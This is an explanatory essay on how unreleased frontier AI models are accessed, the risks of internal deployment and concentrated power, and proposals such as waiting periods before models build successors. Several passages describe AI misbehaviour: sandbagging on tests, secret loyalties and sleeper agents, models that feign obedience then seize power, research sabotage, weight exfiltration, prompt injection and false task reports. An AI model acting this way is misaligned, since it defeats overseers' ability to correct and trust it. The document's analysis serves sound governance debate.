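# Wider access to unreleased frontier AI models: misuse and race risks against concentrated power

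## What access to a frontier model is and who gets it first

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models, and each company's staff can use a new model before anyone else. The company may open it to outsiders weeks or months later, usually with restrictions, but some models are never released. Researchers, commentators and the companies disagree about whether outsiders should get these models sooner, and which outsiders should get them. Wider access can help criminals and help rival developers catch up, while narrow access leaves a powerful tool with a few people whom nobody outside the company can match or easily check.

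In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) criticize people for using "release" and "access" interchangeably. Release determines which parts of a system are available and to whom. Access also depends on whether those people have the hardware, money and skill to use them.

### One model from the laboratory outwards

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which differ in how much the company lets users do. A developer trains such a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. At first, only the developer's own researchers can use the model, mostly to test it.

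Outsiders rarely learn when a model finishes training, but a rough date is available for the one Anthropic released in November because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research for the assessment. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the model codenamed Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The November release is a variant of Model 3, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The public therefore waited between six weeks and a little over three months for it, and by then Anthropic's staff had Model 4.

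In the meantime, the developer's staff use the model for the company's own work, including building the next model. This is called internal deployment. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that during this period the 5.2 model helped its engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Staff who work on the model itself can also retrain it. Few outside rules cover internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report, said that its governance "appears absent". A year later, that was slightly too pessimistic. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still found outside oversight limited, but pointed to new rules in California, New York and the European Union that call for periodic private reports.

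Outside testers get access next. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR and the firm Frontier Design all tested the 5.2 model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Testers set the model tasks and look for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. The version they test can differ from the one the public gets. METR worked with an early version that was better at AI research than the released one, as thezvi notes from Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic has said that during training it limited the model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as writing efficient code for AI chips, which may explain the difference.

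Some outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. OpenAI has signed agreements for such work with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will work with some models that OpenAI has not released.

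A government may also want to inspect a model before the public gets it, and it can influence who else gets early access. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a nominally voluntary framework for federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* for the Associated Press, reports that later that month OpenAI, at the administration's request, offered its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved. In the same statement, OpenAI accepted this limit and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

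Selected partners get access next, usually companies that the developer trusts or wants as customers. Some of them had Fable 5.2 in preview before the November launch, according to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report. Partners can use the model for ordinary work, and if it is good at finding software flaws, they can repair their own systems before attackers have anything comparable. This was the purpose of Anthropic's Project Glasswing earlier in 2026. Google similarly gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders in late October and to everyone else on 10 November, according to a roundup from the technical blog TecAdmin (2026). That gave defenders a head start of only about two weeks. For other models, the partner stage has no planned end. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber went first to a limited number of customers who use it to attack systems with permission, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI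 opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports. Mythos 5.2 is still available only to organisations that Anthropic has approved and to some corporate customers through a code-scanning product.

The general public got Fable 5.2. Anyone can pay to use it within Anthropic's restrictions, either through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

A further stage, which the 5.2 model has not reached, is for the developer to publish the weights for anyone to download. None of the flagship models in TecAdmin's November roundup, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba, came with downloadable weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 did, but models that anyone can download can still be expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running the largest Llama 3.1 takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips,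 which cost about $200,000 at early 2025 prices, even with the weights compressed to half their usual size. Renting machines is cheaper to start with, and small models trained to imitate large ones can run on a personal computer. Even so, a university or a serious criminal group can use published weights more easily than a person with a laptop can.

The order of these stages is industry custom, not a legal requirement. A company can skip the partner stage or launch before a government has reached a decision.

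### Knowing, using and holding

Arguments about "sharing" a model often run together four things that differ greatly in what they let a person do.

The most limited form of access is knowing that a capability exists. For its November assessment, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, other internal data and interviews with researchers, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Someone who knows such a score can prepare for the capability or regulate it, but cannot use it. The public learned less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish argued that an exact account of what drives the company's speed would be commercially sensitive and could give rivals a roadmap. That argument applies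 to Anthropic's methods, and disclosing only what a model can do would give competitors far less to copy.

By having a model, most people mean using it with safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop or detect harmful use. In Fable 5.2, automatic filters block requests for high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, and most requests for biology research. The user gets an answer from an older, weaker Anthropic model instead. Other monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across many requests, since a careful attacker may split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. The filters sometimes block honest users' requests too. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor and that its safeguards are just as robust, though Help Net Security, which reports both claims, relies on the company's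 word for them.

Using a model with fewer safeguards is a greater degree of access, even when the model is identical. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, but Mythos has many of the blocks removed, and Anthropic gives it to organisations that pass its checks for security or life-science work. This is an example of vetted access, in which organisations that the developer or a government has checked and approved can use a restricted model. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published, which gives some idea of the capability the checks restrict. A developer can remove a filter for one customer, but it can't restore AI-research skills that it limited during training in the same way, because no version of the released model has them in full.

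The developer's filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so someone who holds a copy of the weights can use the model without them. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the holder can remove it with further training. People already do this with models whose weights are published. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits leave defenders worse off than attackers who use downloadable models with the guardrails removed.

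The stage at which a person gets access to a model does not determine what kind of access they have. An embedded evaluator may examine a model without filters but have no copy of it, and a minister may know a great deal about a model without ever having used it.

### What a developer can take back

Most outsiders have hosted access, meaning the model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and users send requests and receive answers. The developer can log those requests, limit their number, require proof of identity and block a user at any time. It can also withdraw the whole model and later restore it for selected users. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later, O'Brien reports, the government allowed Mythos 5 back online for a small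 group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot cut off access, because people run their own copies and the developer does not know who has them. The same is true of stolen weights, so a model that stays inside the company is still a risk. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, so nobody can verify the delay. The objection is fair, but it has more to do with how much credit the company deserves than with the danger of theft.

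A developer that hosts a model can cut off a user's future access, but it cannot take back what the user has already obtained, such as working attack code or the solution to a research problem. It also cannot take back outputs collected for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its capability. Anthropic says that others do this to Claude at industrial scale, and that the copies can lack Claude's safeguards. It reports that the protections in Fable 5.2 cut the data these copiers collect by 90% to 99%, which still lets some through. Knowledge of a capability cannot be recalled either, though it helps an attacker much less.

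Revocable access also has drawbacks for users. Solaiman and colleagues list monitoring and blocking among the benefits of hosted models, and changes without notice among the drawbacks. People who run their own copy can keep the same version for as long as they like. Whoever can cut off an attacker's access can also cut off a hospital, a newspaper or a foreign government that has come to depend on the model, and so has power over all of them.

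### The tradeoff

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors through access, copied weights or independent development. However tightly a company guards its model, others may still develop the same capability independently. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the security company Palo Alto Networks expected attackers to have something comparable within six months, and it later said that this timetable had "accelerated significantly", as The Decoder reported in May 2026. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, and nobody can predict precisely when attackers will have a comparable model. Withholding a model usually delays the spread of its capabilities, but the length of the delay is uncertain.

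Concentration risk is the risk that a few people gain power without accountability by using capabilities nobody else has. It grows with the internal-external gap, the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one outsiders can use. People often express this gap as a delay, which can mislead. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that when progress speeds up, the same delay means a larger difference in capability. He also expects the delay to lengthen, because a public launch requires filters, interfaces, legal work and arrangements with cloud companies, none of which helps a developer build its next model. The gap's current size is disputed, though the news site Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had systems far ahead of their public ones, according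 to TRT Haber's summary, *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*.

A company that keeps its best model to itself limits the number of people who could misuse it, but gives those few an advantage over everyone else. Sharing the model reduces that advantage but creates new risks, so neither choice is fully safe. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who acknowledged to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

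One of the three main objections to wider access is misuse, because more users will include more people who want to break into computers or make a biological weapon. How much the model helps them depends on its safeguards and how well the developer has tested them, as Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It depends even more on the kind of access, since a downloadable copy is much more useful to an attacker than a hosted model with filters.

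Another objection to wider access is that a rival company or state could use the model to speed up its own research, or distil it. If the leading developer then hurries to stay ahead, everyone moves faster and takes less care.

The remaining objection to earlier release is that it leaves testers less time to find out what a model can do and where its safeguards fail, which takes weeks. But during those weeks the company has the model almost to itself, so longer testing extends its head start unless its staff also wait to use it.

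## How exclusive access could give insiders power

A few months of exclusive access to a better model can make a company richer and its engineers faster, but it takes several more steps to turn that head start into power that nobody can check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar try to set out those steps in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They examine how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state, and they think it could happen even in an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

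### The argument

Forethought assumes that future AI systems will surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, hacking, strategic planning and persuasion. Much of the advantage would come from running many copies. If these systems used computing power as efficiently as a human brain, a leading company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030, all working around the clock. Whoever directed the copies could put more labour into hacking or military research than the whole world does today. The number of copies depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computing power, the company could run only a thousandth as many.

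Such systems are much less dangerous if everyone has them, because people can then use them to keep each other in check. The argument therefore also depends on a few people having exclusive access. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as training costs rise, and a government might merge those that remain into a single project. Access could also narrow within each company. In 2025, employees could typically use "helpful-only" versions of new models, which do not refuse harmful requests. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reason to restrict these versions, but a chief executive can demand an exemption, for instance by arguing that monitoring slows down work.

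A leader's own staff are normally an obstacle to a coup, because even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order or warn somebody. Forethought's next premise is that AI replaces these people. Once models do a company's research, its leaders no longer need the researchers or have to persuade them.

The last premise is that no outsider can match the insiders or notice what they are doing in time. Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect. In 2025 no rule required a company to disclose what its internal models could do. Insiders could also instruct a model to perform badly when outsiders test it.

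People in this position would have several routes to power. They could use AI to design and build weapons in secret, or to hack military robots that the state already uses. They would not have to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept everyone else from intervening. A head of state could take a slower, political route, using AI to produce propaganda, plan strategy and find weaknesses in the constitution. This would not require robots or secret factories, so it could become possible before AI can replace soldiers.

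### Access and loyalty

Forethought treats exclusive access as one of three dangers, alongside singular loyalty and secret loyalty. Singular loyalty means AI systems openly obey one leader, as when military robots follow a president's orders, even illegal ones. Secret loyalty means an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. Both kinds of loyalty become dangerous when armies or governments use the AI widely, but exclusive access can be dangerous before then because insiders can use the model themselves.

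Wider access helps with only one of the three. If more people can use the best model, no small group has a monopoly on its hacking or strategic skills. But wider access doesn't change who commands an army's robots, and it could make a secret loyalty more dangerous, because every ministry that adopted the compromised model would be relying on a system that secretly serves someone else. To counter secret loyalties, Forethought instead recommends that auditors inspect the training data and the inside of the model, and that armies buy AI from several independent developers.

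The dangers also reinforce each other. A chief executive with exclusive access to the best research model could use it to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which could pass it on to its successors. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In 2025, however, such deception was basic and easy to discover, and hiding a loyalty in a major model took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

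Forethought wants companies to share some capabilities more widely than others. It would keep military capabilities under the oversight of several government bodies and give hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems. It would give AI-research capabilities to employees and auditors, so that nobody can give an AI a loyalty that others cannot detect. It would share strategic capabilities most widely, or at least with all political parties and with foreign governments if publication is too risky. However, whoever chooses the trusted outsiders also has a form of power. Access alone may also achieve little, because a company that can run a million copies of a model still has a large advantage over a parliament that can afford ten.

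### Power without a plot

A company could also gain this kind of power without anyone planning a coup. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research describe how ordinary commercial motives could lead to this. A company that can expand from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions may earn more by using its model than by selling it. Selling it would also let competitors use it. The company therefore keeps its best models to itself and uses each one to help build the next, so its lead grows where outsiders cannot see it. They call this undetected and unconstrained power accumulation, and think it could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

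The risk depends heavily on who inside the company can use the model, which may be the whole staff, selected teams or only the leadership. A smaller group has fewer people who could misuse the model, but also fewer who could notice misuse. An insider who controls the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request, could misuse the model simply by telling it to act in that insider's interest. Stix and colleagues mention a related case from 2025, in which Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok was a public product, and outsiders discovered the instructions. They would have had less chance of doing so with a model that only a few executives used.

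The early steps of this account are more believable than a secret robot army, because they require only that companies follow their interests. But to control a state, a commercially dominant company would still have to turn its lead into political power, perhaps by one of Forethought's routes, or because the government had come to depend on it.

### How large the gap is

Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 2026) reports that there are unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and that people there have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

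The sources are anonymous and the published account gives no scores, so "far more powerful" could mean many things. But some of the evidence is public. With the help of a Claude model that the company has not released, one of Anthropic's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. These are great achievements in mathematics, but they are weak evidence of skill at political strategy or persuasion. Forethought's argument also assumes something close to a model that far surpasses people in virtually every field, and Mills writes that no internal model does so yet.

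The gap can also be measured in time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. OpenAI also held back its speech model Voice Engine for more than a year. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. The public waited at most a little over three months for Fable 5.2, so in these few cases the delay has not grown. But this comparison leaves out models that companies never release. METR came across one such model at Anthropic that dates back to 2022, according to The Indian Express.

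Test scores give a more direct comparison, at least when a developer publishes them for a model it is withholding, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* compares the model's scores with those of the best public models at the time.

| Test | Mythos Preview (withheld) | Best public model listed |
|---|---|---|
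| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 77.8 | 57.7 (GPT-5.4) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 64.7 | 53.1 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| USAMO 2026 (mathematics olympiad) | 97.6 | 95.2 (GPT-5.4) |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 94.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The gap was 20 points in software repair and almost nothing in science questions, where every model scored near the top of the scale, so a single number for the gap would mislead. Anthropic ran the tests on its own model, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that the company gave no false-positive rate for the security tests. Fear of misuse may not have been the only reason to withhold the model. According to R&D World, a shortage of computing power probably contributed. If so, a company can end up with exclusive access partly because it has too few chips to serve everyone.

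Unreleased models also change estimates of how fast AI is improving. Anthropic had estimated its own acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included newer models that were still unreleased. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have claimed that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. But METR's margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is not firm evidence by itself.

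OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare models by a different measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, included figures for its internal models. Lower scores are better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that, on a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in OpenAI's chart, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

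This is unusually direct evidence of a gap, but perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have similar scores, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ greatly in ability. The researcher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.

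### Why the same delay can mean a larger gap

The faster AI progresses, the larger the capability gap that a given lead creates. One common measure of capability is the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every D months, a company whose internal model is L months ahead of public models can handle tasks roughly 2^(L/D) times as long as the public can.

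With a lead of three months and a doubling time of seven months, the factor is 2^(3/7), or about 1.35. If the doubling time falls to four months, the same lead gives 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. To keep the factor at 1.35, the company would then have to release its models after about seven weeks. If the delay grew to six months, as more safety testing might require, the factor would be about 2.8 with the four-month doubling time.

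Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes progress 1.75 times as fast, slightly less than the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic. METR based that estimate on an index of benchmark scores, not task length, so the comparison is loose. Forethought considers a far more extreme case, in which AI fully automates AI research. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would then bring three years' worth of progress in four months. With a seven-month doubling time, task length grows about 35-fold in three years. A company four months ahead of everyone else would then have a lead as large as the difference between GPT-2, which could write a coherent paragraph, and ChatGPT.

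That estimate is a judgement about a situation nobody has observed. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant. METR thinks AI accounts for about 80% of the company's current acceleration, though it calls the figure very uncertain. OpenAI, by contrast, credits its rapid progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal. If OpenAI's explanation holds for the whole industry, the acceleration may level off when investment does. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

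Power also does not rise in proportion to task length. A factor of 1.7 would often hardly matter, but sometimes a small improvement takes a model past a threshold, and insiders can then do something that nobody else can. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which began to produce answers one after another. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted that this would happen at that level. If a similar threshold exists for hacking or persuasion, even a short lead could be decisive while it lasts.

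### Objections and replies

The best-supported objection is that rivals are close behind. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each led the ranking on GPQA Diamond by April 2025, according to Forethought's data from the research group Epoch AI. The field had also grown. Epoch AI's data on the most expensive models covered four groups from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty after that. Public models were still close together in April 2026, when Google's and OpenAI's best models tied at 57 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's scored 53 and Meta's scored 52.

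But public rankings leave out unreleased models. Anthropic ranked third on that index while it was withholding Mythos Preview, which beat the public models on nearly every test the company reported. An outsider who relied on the ranking would have misjudged which company was ahead. This is one reason some people want companies to release the models they use themselves. Close competition does make it hard for one person to gain a monopoly, and it is a strong protection at the current pace of progress. It would be a much weaker one if a few months of automated research brought years of progress. Other companies might still have models as advanced as the leader's, but the public would gain little if four companies had such models instead of one.

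AI companies also have no soldiers. Forethought replies that they could hack or build military robots, but hacking them requires an army that already relies on such robots, and building them requires factories that nobody notices. A company could not do either today, so the lack of soldiers is a good objection to the idea of a chief executive staging a coup in the near future. It does not apply to a president or a general, who already commands an army and lacks only the means to use it without willing soldiers. An alliance between such a person and a company is easier to imagine than a company acting alone.

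Insiders might not be able to control their own models either, but that would do little to protect the public. Mills's sources describe the most advanced models as difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Nobody would rely on an openly disobedient model for a coup. Forethought is more worried about a model that only pretends to obey, because the coup might succeed and the AI might then take power from the plotters.

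Employees can talk, and so far they do, as the Axios report shows. Information can also get out by accident. The public first heard of Mythos in March 2026 after a default setting in Anthropic's publishing software exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, as The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes. But Anthropic published the model's test results less than two weeks later, so the leak did not reveal a secret the company meant to keep for long. People who learn about a model from a leak also still can't use it.

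Leaks also depend on enough employees understanding the work. That is still the case at Anthropic, where people direct the research. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company equally. Still, if AI keeps taking over research tasks, fewer people will know enough to warn anyone. Forethought recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, but this helps only while some employees know enough to report a problem.

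Governments can intervene only when they know about a model. Anthropic had already announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the United States intervened over them in June 2026. For internal models, outsiders still depend largely on the developer's cooperation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used private data to assess Anthropic's July models. It agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public could not have worked this out from released models, and METR had the data only because Anthropic invited it to do the review. The new private reports to regulators depend less on a developer's invitation.

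A government that takes over the leading developers to keep their models safe may become the insider itself. A few officials would then have the exclusive access that a few executives had before, along with an army and the power to keep things secret. Forethought accepts that a single national project could reduce racing between companies and protect model weights better. It still advises against one unless other risks make it necessary, and wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee any project that goes ahead.

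## Proposals to make companies release what they use themselves

Forethought wants companies to share their models' most dangerous abilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access to them. By late 2026, people were also debating the narrower question of whether a company should be allowed to use a new model to build the next one before the public has access to it. That debate grew out of a proposal that did not require companies to release anything.

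### Waiting periods without release

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. During the wait, the company could sell the model or keep it to itself.

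Amodei wants to prevent a chain of development in which each model builds the next without any person intervening or understanding the work. He says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. He does not want to keep AI out of AI research altogether. Companies have for years used models to write code that filters data and to speed up calculations on their chips, and he considers this unremarkable.

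Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment. The wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, Axios, 2026). Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times).

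Research continues during such a wait because the company's researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland similarly expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both calculations use a forecasting model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so they do not confirm each other.

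Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not provide that much time. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait, and thinks many years of slower progress are necessary. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can build powerful AI safely. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further than any waiting period. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

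### Patel's amendment

Two days after Amodei's essay, Patel endorsed the waiting period. He also proposed an industry-wide rule that no AI company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

Amodei's waiting period starts when training ends, so a company can build and test its safeguards while it waits, whereas Patel's starts at public release, when most of that work is already finished. Fable 5.2 reportedly finished training in August or September 2026 and came out on 9 November. A 90-day wait from the end of training would have ended between late October and late December. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic could not have used the model to build a successor until 7 February 2027. Model 4 had finished training by October, but Anthropic could not have used it for that purpose until 90 days after releasing it.

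Patel says companies should make sure a model is honest and helpful, and build filters and monitors against biological weapons and cyberattacks, before they release it, and he does not ask them to release every model. The public version might even refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign adversaries could not use it to build their next model while American companies wait. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable, the more restricted version of the same model, were also available to the public.

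He expects the rule to show the public and governments what AI can do, keep the leading company from gaining too much power, make companies race less, and help developers find and correct faults in their models' behaviour.

Without such a rule, Patel expects companies to withhold more and more, both because launches take effort to prepare and because he thinks releases may become unpopular. He expects AI to start doing some white-collar jobs from beginning to end within a year or two. Each new release could then threaten another group of workers and provoke the government, while internal research would not. Neera Tanden, a former Biden White House adviser, responded to the Axios report on unreleased models by arguing that nobody should release technology they cannot control, IBTimes UK reports. A company could meet that demand by withholding a model from the public while still using it internally.

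Customers may also matter less to these companies than they used to. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. The fund estimates that training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude together take over 70% of its computing power. These are an investor's figures, but if they are roughly right, Anthropic already uses much more of its computing power for itself than for its customers.

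That does not mean public releases are about to end. The forum essay *Model access for third-parties*, from the summer of 2026, gave a roughly 10% chance that the models then awaiting release would be the last that nearly anyone could buy. One reader was surprised that the estimate was even that high, and asked how AI companies could keep increasing revenue without better models to sell. Companies have released stronger models since, including Fable 5.2.

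Lifland has made the related point that delaying a model's release to protect the public can widen the internal-external gap if the company keeps using the model internally. The company goes on building better models while everyone else sees only weaker ones, so the public has less warning and less time to adapt. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which would widen the gap if its staff kept using them. But it also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and delaying both release and internal use need not widen the gap.

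### Why release might have to come first

Patel's central argument has three premises:

1. If a company does not trust a model enough for a dangerous use, it should not put the model to a more dangerous one.
2. Building a successor is more dangerous than public use, because the successor will be able to do everything the current model can do and more.
3. The problems a company has to solve before the public can safely use a model are a subset of those it has to solve before the model can safely build its successor.

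A model too dangerous for the public is therefore also too dangerous to use in building its successor. Patel compares a company that ignores this to someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with the baby.

The comparison with a dog works only if the model is dangerous no matter who uses it. Morphine's danger depends on who gets it, so a hospital can reasonably let its doctors use the drug while refusing to give it to passers-by. Whether Patel is right about a particular model therefore depends on why the company is withholding it.

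Suppose a model reliably does what its developer wants, but hostile users can easily trick it. Someone could get its help with a pathogen by pretending to be a vaccine researcher. Some of its millions of users will try this, but far fewer of the company's own researchers will, since the company has hired them and can identify them. The company can also monitor its staff more strictly than its customers, by recording everything and stopping work whenever something looks odd. It may therefore be able to use the model safely before it can release it safely. Resistance to strangers' tricks is essential for release but much less important for internal research, so the subset premise is, strictly speaking, false.

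Patel answers that monitors too weak to catch a model helping with a bioweapon can't be trusted to catch AI agents that corrupt the next model's training data. This is persuasive if the company uses the same monitors for both jobs. But a filter for dangerous biology in conversations is a different tool from a check on changes to training code, and one can fail while the other works.

An easily tricked model can still do harm inside a company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that a malicious employee could get a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government. Outsiders could also hide instructions in web pages or code that the model reads. An internal model is exposed to fewer people who want to trick it than a public one, but one successful trick could affect every later model.

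Suppose instead that a model refuses every request for help with a weapon, however clever the wording, but deceives its developer. The public could use it without trouble. Inside the company, it could quietly sabotage research in ways Transformer describes, such as altering some numbers, hiding inconvenient results or sending researchers after false leads. This case fits the subset premise, because the company has solved the problems of public release and still has others to solve. But 90 days without trouble would then be weak evidence that the model can safely build its successor.

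AdamYedidia found Patel's essay very convincing overall but has doubts about this point. One of Patel's exceptions, which lets the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, makes the problem worse because the public cannot see how the model behaves when it does that work. Public use would still reveal some faults, since millions of people try things that a few testers would never think of. A model that tells customers it has finished a task when it hasn't may well do the same to its developer. But a model that behaves badly only when it has a chance to influence its successor could get through the 90 days without any complaints.

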